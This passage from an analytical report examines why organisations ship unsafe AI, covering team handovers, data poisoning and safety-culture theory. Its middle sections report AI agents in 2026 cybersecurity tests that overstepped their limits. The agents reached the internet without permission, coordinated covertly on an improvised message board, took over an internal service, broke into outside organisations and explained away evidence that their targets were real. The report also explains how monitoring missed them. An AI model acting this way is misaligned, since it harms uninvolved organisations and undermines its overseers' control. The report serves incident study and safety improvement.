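Commercial pressure can also favour safety. Customers leave products that fail, and banks and hospitals may refuse to buy a model whose decisions they cannot explain. Practitioners in two studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed said that work on explaining a model's output won support once customers visibly asked for it. Others persuade their managers by pointing to the company's reputation or the risk of breaking the law. The legal argument works particularly well in companies that already have a strong legal department.

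A company's financial incentive to make its model reliable depends on how much of the cost of a failure it bears. Suppose another month of testing costs a company £2 million and lowers the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%. A failure would cost the company £10 million and everyone else £40 million. The extra month saves the company an expected £0.8 million (0.08 × £10 million), which is less than the testing costs. But it saves society as a whole an expected £4 million, twice the cost of the testing. The company would have a financial reason to test only if it had to bear more than £25 million of the harm, through lost sales, fines or compensation.

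For the market to reward fixing a fault, customers also have to notice it. They notice when an assistant crashes, so a company that fixes the crashes will sell more. They may not object to an assistant that flatters them, so the market can reward that fault, as it briefly seemed to do with GPT-4o.

Some practitioners worry about relying on the business case at all. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity, or behaved ethically only when it suited their business. Practitioners said that arguments based on profit tended to produce superficial compliance. The commercial case is therefore strongest for faults that are visible, frequent and expensive for the company, and weakest for rare faults that mainly hurt other people, which a short test is also likely to miss.

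## Knowledge lost between teams

A company with enough time and money to fix a fault can still release the model with it, because the person who knows about the fault often can't do anything about it. In the chest-scan example, a radiographer knows about the scanner's mark, a data scientist could cover it up, and a manager decides when the hospital starts using the model. Dividing the work lets each of them become good at one part, but someone then has to pass the knowledge on, and middlemen were no help to the laser builders.

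### Requirements, data and finished models

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. They studied the problems that data scientists, who build models, have working with software engineers, who build products around those models. Most problems arose in agreeing what the model should do, getting data for the model team, and integrating the finished model into the product.

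Thirteen organisations built the model first and designed a product around it later, while another 13 started with a product and added a model. Both approaches caused problems. Product teams that set requirements without consulting data scientists sometimes promised things a model could not do. For example, one project manager wanted to claim that a model would never raise a false alarm. Model teams that started first often received some data and a request for high accuracy, but no description of how anyone would use the model. The two organisations that planned the product and the model together reported fewer problems, though this sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

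Requirements for the model rarely went beyond accuracy and data security. Only two participants from model teams said they had received a fairness requirement. A team whose only target is accuracy has no reason to look for the most robust of several equally accurate models.

Data caused the most frustration. In most of the organisations, the people who built the model had not collected the data and did not fully understand them. One data scientist, who received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows, wanted to spend a week or two with someone who knew the data, because a team that misinterprets something will build on the mistake. Another participant worked with records of up to 10,000 columns. Other teams kept adding columns, and nobody could keep track of them. Model teams also often knew little about the data their model would receive in use, so they could not check whether their training data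 were similar.

When the model goes into the product, even ordinary words can cause confusion. Data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean speed. At one company, the two teams made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late in the project.

Often neither the model team nor the product team took responsibility for testing. Many data scientists thought their job ended once they had delivered an accurate model, but several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system. Some established software companies left the testing to a quality department that had never tested machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their product behaved in use, and the model team could not always see this data.

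Nahar and colleagues spoke to few managers and no clients, and about half of their participants worked mainly on machine learning, so product teams might describe the problems differently. But *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 studies involving more than 4,758 practitioners and found many of the same complaints, including vague goals, neglected system tests and teams unprepared to work with other specialists. These studies describe practitioners' difficulties but don't measure how many faulty products resulted.

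### What small organisations do not write down

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups but some at larger companies and in a city government. They use the term institutional knowledge for information that a team shares but does not record. For example, an employee of a language-learning company had a sense, from past user complaints, of which of the model's errors mattered. Another participant occasionally checked the data for errors they had noticed before. People passed such knowledge on in conversation or built it into their code, usually without explaining why. Only the participant from the city government described a deliberate effort to document it.

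Leaving knowledge unwritten may work well in a team of five who share an office, because anyone can ask, but the team can lose that knowledge when someone leaves. Participants at one organisation in Nahar and colleagues' study said they had lost knowledge about a model, and even the model itself, through staff turnover.

Small organisations also find it harder to test their models. Several practitioners knew that retraining can change a model's faults. Large companies often deal with this by training several versions and keeping the best, but only the most technology-focused company in Hopkins and Booth's study did so.

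One start-up had a model that analysed videos of dogs. Each time it retrained the model on more videos, the results could get worse in ways it could not predict, so it added new kinds of data only when users' needs required it. Hopkins and Booth point out that such caution can prolong a model's biases. The company could keep old versions of its models and data, which it needed for comparison, only because Google had given it free cloud credits.

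D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNets, and the models' accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The best of five models is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly estimated, then, a company that trains five and picks the best on pixelated images would gain nearly 3 points of accuracy on them (1.16 × 2.4) over a company that trains only one.

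Hopkins and Booth describe several practitioners who relied on users to catch the model's mistakes. An executive at a healthcare start-up considered its model's blind spots low-risk because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, though the patient might not consider that a low risk. Hopkins and Booth also cite research showing that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better without it. Relying on users therefore creates another handover, because users need to know when to distrust the model.

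### Defending a model against attack

Defending a model against deliberate attacks requires knowledge of both machine learning and security, which different people usually have. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, and the damage may not show until people use the finished model. Attackers once did this to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and made it flag harmless files.

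In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked 21 data scientists and engineers why companies so rarely defend their models against adversarial attacks. Nearly half had never heard of these attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

Participants knew little about attacks on models partly because they mostly learned what their projects, degrees and compliance courses required, and these hardly ever covered such attacks. One participant's company security course taught staff not to write their passwords on sticky notes. The main exception was a data scientist in defence, who saw attacks on models all the time. Even his clients often did not ask for protection, so his team had to insist on it.

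Most participants also could not judge how much danger their models were in. Only one had tested a model for these weaknesses, and none monitored their models for attacks. One team leader promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model, but people typing in strange values are unlikely to find an input that an attacker would calculate. Another participant, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers. But an attacker can work out misleading inputs just by sending queries and studying the answers.

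Even participants who understood the danger faced organisational obstacles. Teams often did not know what other teams did with the data, and several participants had no contact with their company's security specialists. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting the model, some participants named the security staff, the web developers or the owner of the company. Deadlines left little time for defences, some of which also make a model less accurate. One participant thought the security staff should adapt to the modellers, not the other way round.

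Mink and colleagues recruited participants through the freelancing website Upwork. Freelancers probably see less of a client's organisation than permanent employees do, so the interviews may make teams seem more isolated than they are. The interviews also provide little evidence about frontier developers, who now pay people to attack their models before release.

### How a warning gets lost

Suppose the supermarket lets customers correct the fruit checkout when it names the wrong fruit, and uses their corrections to retrain the model. A data engineer notices 300 photographs of mangoes labelled "banana", each with the same small green sticker. They all came from a handful of loyalty cards. If the model learns this pattern, anyone who puts that sticker on a mango can buy it for the price of a banana. The product owner, who decides what the checkout does, could stop the company using customers'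 corrections, but only if the data engineer's warning reaches them.

| Step | How the warning could be lost | Similar experience in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer reports the photographs | The engineer doesn't know that the company uses them for training, and says nothing | A data engineer knew little about what the model team would build (Mink and colleagues) |
| A data scientist investigates | The data scientist assumes these are ordinary labelling mistakes, sees that accuracy is still 96%, and moves on | Model teams rarely had targets beyond accuracy and data security (Nahar and colleagues) |
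| The security team gives advice | It finds no break-in and says that labels are not its job | A manager had never worked on a project with the security team (Mink and colleagues) |
| The project manager reports to the product owner | The weekly report mentions a "minor data issue" | Data scientists said that managers knew too little about machine learning (Nahar and colleagues) |
| The product owner decides | Nobody has mentioned theft, so the launch goes ahead | Product teams made promises without consulting data scientists (Nahar and colleagues) |

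The data scientist's mistake is easy to make because the ordinary test photographs contain no green stickers. The model would still name 96% of the fruits in them correctly after learning the trick.

The warning can be lost even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. If it has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, it has only a 33% chance of getting through them all (0.8⁵). If the engineer can also write directly to the product owner, and this works half the time, the chance that the warning arrives rises to about 56%. It can't rise above 80%, however reliable the direct line is, because there is still a 20% chance that the engineer says nothing.

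Passing on every warning would not solve the problem either, because a product owner who receives 50 a week will soon suffer from alert fatigue. Somebody has to filter the warnings, but that person needs to understand what they are rejecting and tell the sender why. The data engineer could then reply that the stickers were no accident. Without an answer, the engineer can't tell whether the company considered the warning or lost it.

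### When one company trains the model and another uses it

Many companies now build products on models that other companies have trained. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that summarises doctors' appointments. One organisation trains a language model, and another adapts it using data from two hospitals. The app's developer usually knows its direct suppliers but may not know who supplied them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers call this limited view the "accountability horizon".

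An organisation can therefore make a mistake that nobody inside it could notice. Suppose the hospital with the chest scans adapts a supplier's model and tests it on a public collection of X-rays. If the supplier already trained the model on those X-rays, data leakage compromises the test, but the evidence is in the supplier's records.

Suppliers can also change a model after a customer has tested it. Hopkins and colleagues note that an update can break products built on the model, and that the customer may be unable to undo it. Teams in the same company can at least sort the problem out internally. Each company in the chain can also add its own standing instructions, called a system prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that the other companies and the users often won't know about these instructions.

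Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who had published language models on the site and 95 who had used models from it in their own software. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models.

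Even good documentation can be hard to find. Model publishers and users gave significantly different answers about where 16 of 20 kinds of information belonged. For example, most publishers put the training settings in a general introductory file, while more users looked for them in a separate configuration file than anywhere else. Fewer than a third of either group had traced a model's origins further back than the model it was directly based on. If someone discovers a fault in an old model, many people who use its descendants may not know it could affect them.

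*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves mainly for commercial reasons. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, about 65% of the publishers who answered said time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully, and only about 13% said the same of competition. But these publishers give their models away, so they have fewer secrets to protect than companies that sell access, and both explanations may be right. Only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most.

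### Keeping an independent check

Dividing the work also has a safety benefit, because a second team can find problems the first one overlooked. People who build a model tend to test for the problems they had in mind while building it. One user, who tested models instead of trusting the people who made them, told Ajibode and colleagues that many did not perform as well as their documentation claimed.

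A second testing team helps more if it is skilled and designs its own tests. Suppose a model has 20 faults and its developers have a 60% chance of finding each one, so they miss eight on average. A second team that repeats the developers' tests will miss the same eight. An equally skilled team that designs its own tests will reduce the number to about three (20 × 0.4 × 0.4). A separate quality department that knows little about machine learning, and has only a 10% chance of finding each fault, will leave about seven. The real benefit of a skilled second team is probably smaller, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

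The best arrangement is for developers and testers to share information but judge the model separately. Testers can run their own tests first so that the developers' opinions do not influence them. They can then read the developers' notes on weak points, talk to the people who collected the data, and test again. They should not report to the person responsible for the launch date. Outside contractors are more independent than internal testers, but they often rely on the developer for access.

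Mink and colleagues recommend "champions", members of a machine-learning team who take a particular interest in security and encourage their colleagues to talk to security specialists. A company can have champions and still leave the final judgement to a separate security team. Champions have improved security habits in ordinary software development, but Mink and colleagues did not test them in machine learning. They also warn that a champion may not know how to build a defence.

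When one company supplies a model to another, the customer can run its own tests, but it also needs the supplier to list known weaknesses and announce changes. Standard documentation templates could include some of this information, but they are less likely to include something an employee noticed last week and does not yet understand. For example, a tester who receives only the finished fruit checkout would probably never think to put a green sticker on a mango, while one who has talked to the data engineer would try it straight away.

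## Safety culture and the causes of incidents

Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits for handling warnings, errors and departures from its rules. Most theories about it come from accidents in chemical plants, spacecraft and nuclear power stations. In 2026, models that AI developers were testing reached the open internet, and some broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The developers published detailed accounts of what went wrong, which can be used to check how well the older theories explain these incidents.

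### How careful organisations have accidents

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers push staff to cut costs and staff try to reduce their workload, so the organisation drifts towards the third boundary. Staff can see a budget or a backlog, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident.

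Extra safeguards can hide the drift. Suppose a site has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90% of dangerous events. One event in 1,000 gets past all three. If two of them lapse, one in 10 gets through, but everything looks the same as before until one does.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. Engineers had known since 1981 that gas could damage the rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that each time they found damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, without hiding the problem or breaking the rules. The damage came to seem normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She also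 described structural secrecy, where work is so specialised that nobody sees all the evidence at once.

The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had seen worse soot after a cold launch but could not put a number on the danger, and his managers overruled him. The figures existed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

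(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 1 in 300

The managers had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. Boisjoly was right, but his organisation wanted a measurement, which put him in much the same position as the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so faults interact in ways nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because it makes the system more complex. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light misled the operators into thinking a valve had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close it.

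Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley disagreed. They studied American aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting whoever knows most make the decision. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. Researchers call such places high-reliability organisations.

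In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two views using the history of American nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow. In one case from the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they believed a real missile had been launched. In 2026 some AI models made the opposite mistake and mistook real systems for part of a test.

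### What people at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of their hacking ability. The organisational question is why the test was still running. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what its staff noticed and when.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board to contact other agents | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
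| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and let hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led staff to the agents, and then to their part in the Hugging Face break-in | They stopped the test |

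The break-in happened from 11 to 13 July, so OpenAI had two weeks after the June alarm to prevent it. The June responders also recognised that agents were using the service as a message board. At least two groups in the company had therefore seen the agents communicating before the tests resumed, but the people in charge in July did not understand that this was happening or why it mattered.

OpenAI was also slow to realise what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data were safe.

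Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident, and that some of those signs should have led to an earlier response. But these warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many other alarms its on-call staff dealt with in June, or why they thought this one could wait.

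Two other causes lay in how OpenAI ran its tests. One was that it did not monitor them with its software for spotting signs of misbehaviour in models' chains of thought, though it already used this software on many training runs and most internal coding. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates what monitoring could have done at the time, because OpenAI has since used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour.

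The other cause was that some tasks in the test may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700)). ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI says that looking into this is part of its investigation. If someone had removed the doubtful tasks before the test, far fewer agents would have had a reason to look for a way round them.

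Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, none of whom OpenAI paid. They read over a thousand transcripts and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the break-in, according to Fortune (2026), and it could redact anything that was not public. Their review did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the warnings in May and June, though a company has little reason to invent a warning it missed.

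### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training of the research model that was mainly responsible. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security and safety work. It is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

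One change directly addresses the decision of 27 June. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alarms, responders now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Previously a test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it, just as the burden was on Boisjoly to show that the launch was dangerous.

The new rule makes sense if a pause is cheap. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, c the cost of a pause and H the cost of letting a real incident continue. Pausing is worthwhile if

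p > c / H

If a pause costs £20,000 and an incident costs £5 million, staff should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.4%, or one in 250. But if 249 of every 250 alarms are false, responders will develop alert fatigue and be tempted to declare an alarm false after five minutes instead of investigating it.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September, after the changes, and paused training for the second time in three months. The new safeguards may have been incomplete, the models may have become better at getting round them, or OpenAI may have been catching incidents it would once have missed.

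### One contractor and several developers

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents after reading about OpenAI's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's model Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Irregular, a contractor that builds tests for AI developers, had created the environments. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed either.

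Like the light at Three Mile Island, the instruction described what Anthropic intended, not the actual state of the connection. Each company seems to have assumed that the other had closed the connection, or that there was nothing to close.

Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it used software to review just a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Trying to open a web page from inside the test environment before the runs began would have revealed the fault.

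Anthropic missed this during a large security drive. From early April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The drive covered access to its models, computing clusters and internal services. By its own account, the company overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders. Effort and goodwill were evidently not enough, because nobody had included the contractor's network among the things to protect.

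Irregular's part is harder to judge. In one test, a made-up company's name was also a real company's domain name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that staff believed the name was unused, and attributes the mistake to human oversight. It also says that internet access was made available "unintentionally". According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security experts complained that this account left important questions unanswered. Irregular's account added nothing to what the developers had already disclosed and did not give the total number of incidents.

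OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had reached the internet in tests by Irregular. By September Anthropic had counted a fourth incident of its own, also in a test by Irregular. Developers that share a contractor are exposed to the same mistakes. If three developers each used a different contractor, and each contractor had a 5% chance of leaving a connection open, the chance that all three would do so would be about 1 in 8,000. If the developers shared a contractor that set up every test in the same way, the chance would be 1 in 20. A shared contractor could also be the first to spot a pattern and warn its other customers, but only if somebody there is looking for one.

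Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Outside testers of its unreleased models must now confirm before each test that the environment is closed, check that the task is solvable and monitor the model as it works. They should also write limits as instructions ("do not use the internet") instead of claims ("you have no internet access"), because an instruction still applies when a misconfigured network has made the claim false.

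In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models: they had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had pursued a narrow task recklessly. The later explanation seems fairer, but the change shows why a company's initial account of an incident should not be treated as final.

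### How well the theories fit

Rasmussen's theory explains part of what happened. Both companies had safeguards that they used elsewhere but not in these tests, and nothing visible went wrong for months. Rasmussen thought that pressure caused drift, but evidence of such pressure is missing here. Neither company has said that cost or a deadline influenced its decisions, although OpenAI's quick return to testing is consistent with that.

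His picture also needs to change to fit AI. In a chemical plant, the boundary of safe operation stays roughly fixed and the organisation drifts towards it. At an AI developer, the boundary moves too. A test environment that could contain last year's model may not contain this year's, so a company could become unsafe while still following all its rules.

The on-call decision of 27 June looks like the normalisation of deviance, since staff saw something abnormal, considered it and let it continue. But Vaughan described a habit that formed over years, and OpenAI has published only one such decision. Structural secrecy fits better, because one team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but leaders still did not know about it in July. Neither idea explains the tests by Irregular, where nobody noticed anything abnormal.

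The way OpenAI's agents interacted fits Perrow's idea of complexity. The company meant them to work separately, but they interacted through a service that it had installed partly to reduce their direct contact with the internet. But the test was not tightly coupled, because staff could have stopped it at any time in those two weeks and lost only some computing time. Irregular's open connection was not even complex. These accidents were avoidable, which favours the Berkeley group's view that good habits can prevent accidents.

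The evidence for copying high-reliability organisations is weak. The Berkeley group chose to study organisations that already had good safety records, so it could not show that their habits caused those records. Nobody has compared AI developers that have these habits with developers that don't.

### Safety rules that change without notice

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks in which they state what tests they will run for dangerous abilities and what they will do about the results. If a company relaxes its framework, a practice that used to break the rules may become acceptable, but this kind of drift leaves a written record.

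Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He checked whether a reader would learn about each change that mattered from the company's own announcement or list of changes. Of 392 such changes, the companies did not mention 118 (30%) at all. For another 134 (34%), they named only the general kind of commitment involved, or did not say what had happened to it. On a strict definition, which counts both groups, 64% of the changes were silent.

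Google DeepMind, for example, used to set one danger threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research from its 2020–2024 rate, "e.g. 2x". The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0, which dropped its pledge to pause. On the strict definition, 58 of the 86 changes in that revision were silent.

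Companies also failed to properly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu notes that structural secrecy could explain why announcements are incomplete, but not why they are less complete for weakenings. Organisations that display one set of rules and follow another would produce this pattern, but so would employees who are proud of what they have added. Zhu does not claim to know the motive.

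He found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but this figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those are included, slightly under half of all the changes were weakenings. Some of these may have been sensible, since a company can drop a requirement because it turned out to be useless.

The figures also depend on how Zhu counted. When he grouped commitments by section, the strict rate of silent changes fell from 64% to 49%. He used Claude to help classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently. Other AI models agreed with him well on whether a change mattered, but poorly on whether the company had fully announced it. The 30% is therefore more reliable than the 64%. Zhu also didn't compare AI companies with other industries, so his figures don't show whether airlines or banks do better.

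### Whether people speak up

An organisation can only respond to employees' concerns if they raise them. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as negative, which could damage their working relationships. Others thought that speaking up would make no difference.

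David Gray Widder and colleagues studied software engineers in *It's about power* (2023), using a survey of 115 people and 21 interviews. Participants easily identified ethical concerns, from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, but had much more trouble getting anything done about them. Their insecure circumstances limited what they could risk, and their organisations rewarded other things. Training engineers to recognise ethical problems therefore won't achieve much if they have no power to act. Neither study shows how often silence leads to an accident.

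A willingness to speak up can also make an organisation look worse. Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but they recorded more, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to report them. Similarly, if one AI developer has five incidents and finds four, while another has ten and finds one, the second will appear to have a quarter as many incidents as the first when it actually has twice as many. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, so a developer that has disclosed none may only have searched less.

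In October 2026 David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in the Atlantic called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to the Indian Express, his main argument is that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without taking enough care. The company relies on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. Robinson thinks models are now too dangerous for this and wants safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power.

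Robinson was well placed to judge because he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. But his essay is one former employee's testimony, and whether the company took enough care is a matter of opinion. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. It has done both, but it paused training after its agents had escaped, which is close to Robinson's complaint.

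In November, Axios reported disagreement inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Business Today's summary, some employees think the risks are serious enough that their companies should reconsider how they develop new models. Some believe the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Some fear that executives will put commercial interests ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back a release even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

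Two dozen sources are enough to show that the disagreement exists, but not how common it is. Worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Their fears about what executives might do are also predictions. The testimony is most useful where others can check it, such as on whether a team had the power to stop a launch and ever used it.

### Where aviation and nuclear power are good models

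The most useful lesson from aviation is to learn from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, so the industry can learn from errors that hurt nobody. OpenAI's team saw a near miss of this kind in May. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst.

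AI developers currently fall furthest short on the independence of incident investigations. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and has the legal power to demand evidence. METR and Redwood had only the access that OpenAI agreed to give them. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, but Anthropic still signed it voluntarily.

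After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers may have a similar interest in each other's safety. The Hugging Face incident, for example, led Anthropic to check its own tests. But most American nuclear operators at the time had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by revealing a weakness. AI developers compete directly, and inspectors would need to see some commercially valuable information.

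The technology differs too. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick because thousands of similar valves have been in use for years. A new AI model has no such record and may behave differently from the one before, so failure rates measured on one model could be badly wrong for the next. OpenAI's agents searched for a way round the safeguards, which a valve does not do. AI incidents can also go unnoticed, unlike aircraft crashes. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know about the break-in until Anthropic told them.

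Another difficulty with Robinson's comparison is that aviation became safe largely through the trial and error he wants AI companies to give up. Investigators wrote many of its rules after fatal crashes. If a single AI accident could be catastrophic, developers can't learn that way and would have to rely on near misses and on analysing hazards in advance.

AI developers can stop work more easily than pilots or reactor operators, because they can halt a test within minutes and restart it the next day. A pilot can't halt a flight in mid-air, and a reactor needs cooling long after its operators shut it down. OpenAI would have lost very little by pausing its test on 27 June.

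## Measures that have been tried, and the evidence for them

Most measures meant to make models safer are documents or procedures, such as a form that accompanies a dataset, a list of questions or an outside audit. These can help people notice a problem without changing what they do about it, and even a change in what they do may not make the deployed model safer. Researchers have mostly studied what people notice and what they think of a measure, and have rarely checked whether a measure affected a model in use.

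### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet is a document that the builders of a dataset write for its users. It explains, for example, where the data came from and how the builders selected it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the idea because machine learning had no standard way to document data. A model card does the same for a finished model. If the supermarket team recorded in a datasheet that it had deleted the blurred photographs, whoever trained the next fruit model would know to replace them.

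Boyd, in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help people notice problems. In July 2020, Boyd gave 23 machine learning practitioners and students a request from an imaginary jewellery chain for cameras that could detect faces and, later, recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants had about 25 minutes to look at 171 photographs and plan the work, thinking aloud. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, selected at random, also received a datasheet, which included the fact that the photographs came from a website with mostly white, male users.

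Ten of the 11 participants who had a datasheet opened it without prompting. Seven of the 11 mentioned an ethical problem while they worked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. If datasheets made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time, so the numbers alone are weak evidence. The recordings and notes are more persuasive, because four of the seven raised their first concern while reading the datasheet. One participant joked that much of it was irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them, and began to feel uncomfortable.

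The gap was smaller for the imbalance in the photographs, which five of the 11 participants with a datasheet and four of the 12 without one mentioned while working. Simply asking participants also worked well. When Boyd interviewed them afterwards, the other eight without a datasheet all named an ethical problem, three of them before Boyd asked about ethics directly. The only participant who never named one had a datasheet but did not open it.

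The datasheet may also have affected what participants planned to do. The four who considered looking for a different dataset all had a datasheet. But nobody trained a model, so the experiment did not test how a deployed system would behave. The effect on how many problems get fixed could be much smaller than the effect on how many engineers notice them. If half the engineers who notice a problem act on it, and half of those actions work, a datasheet that raises the share who notice from 33% to 64% would raise the share of problems fixed only from about 8% to 16%.

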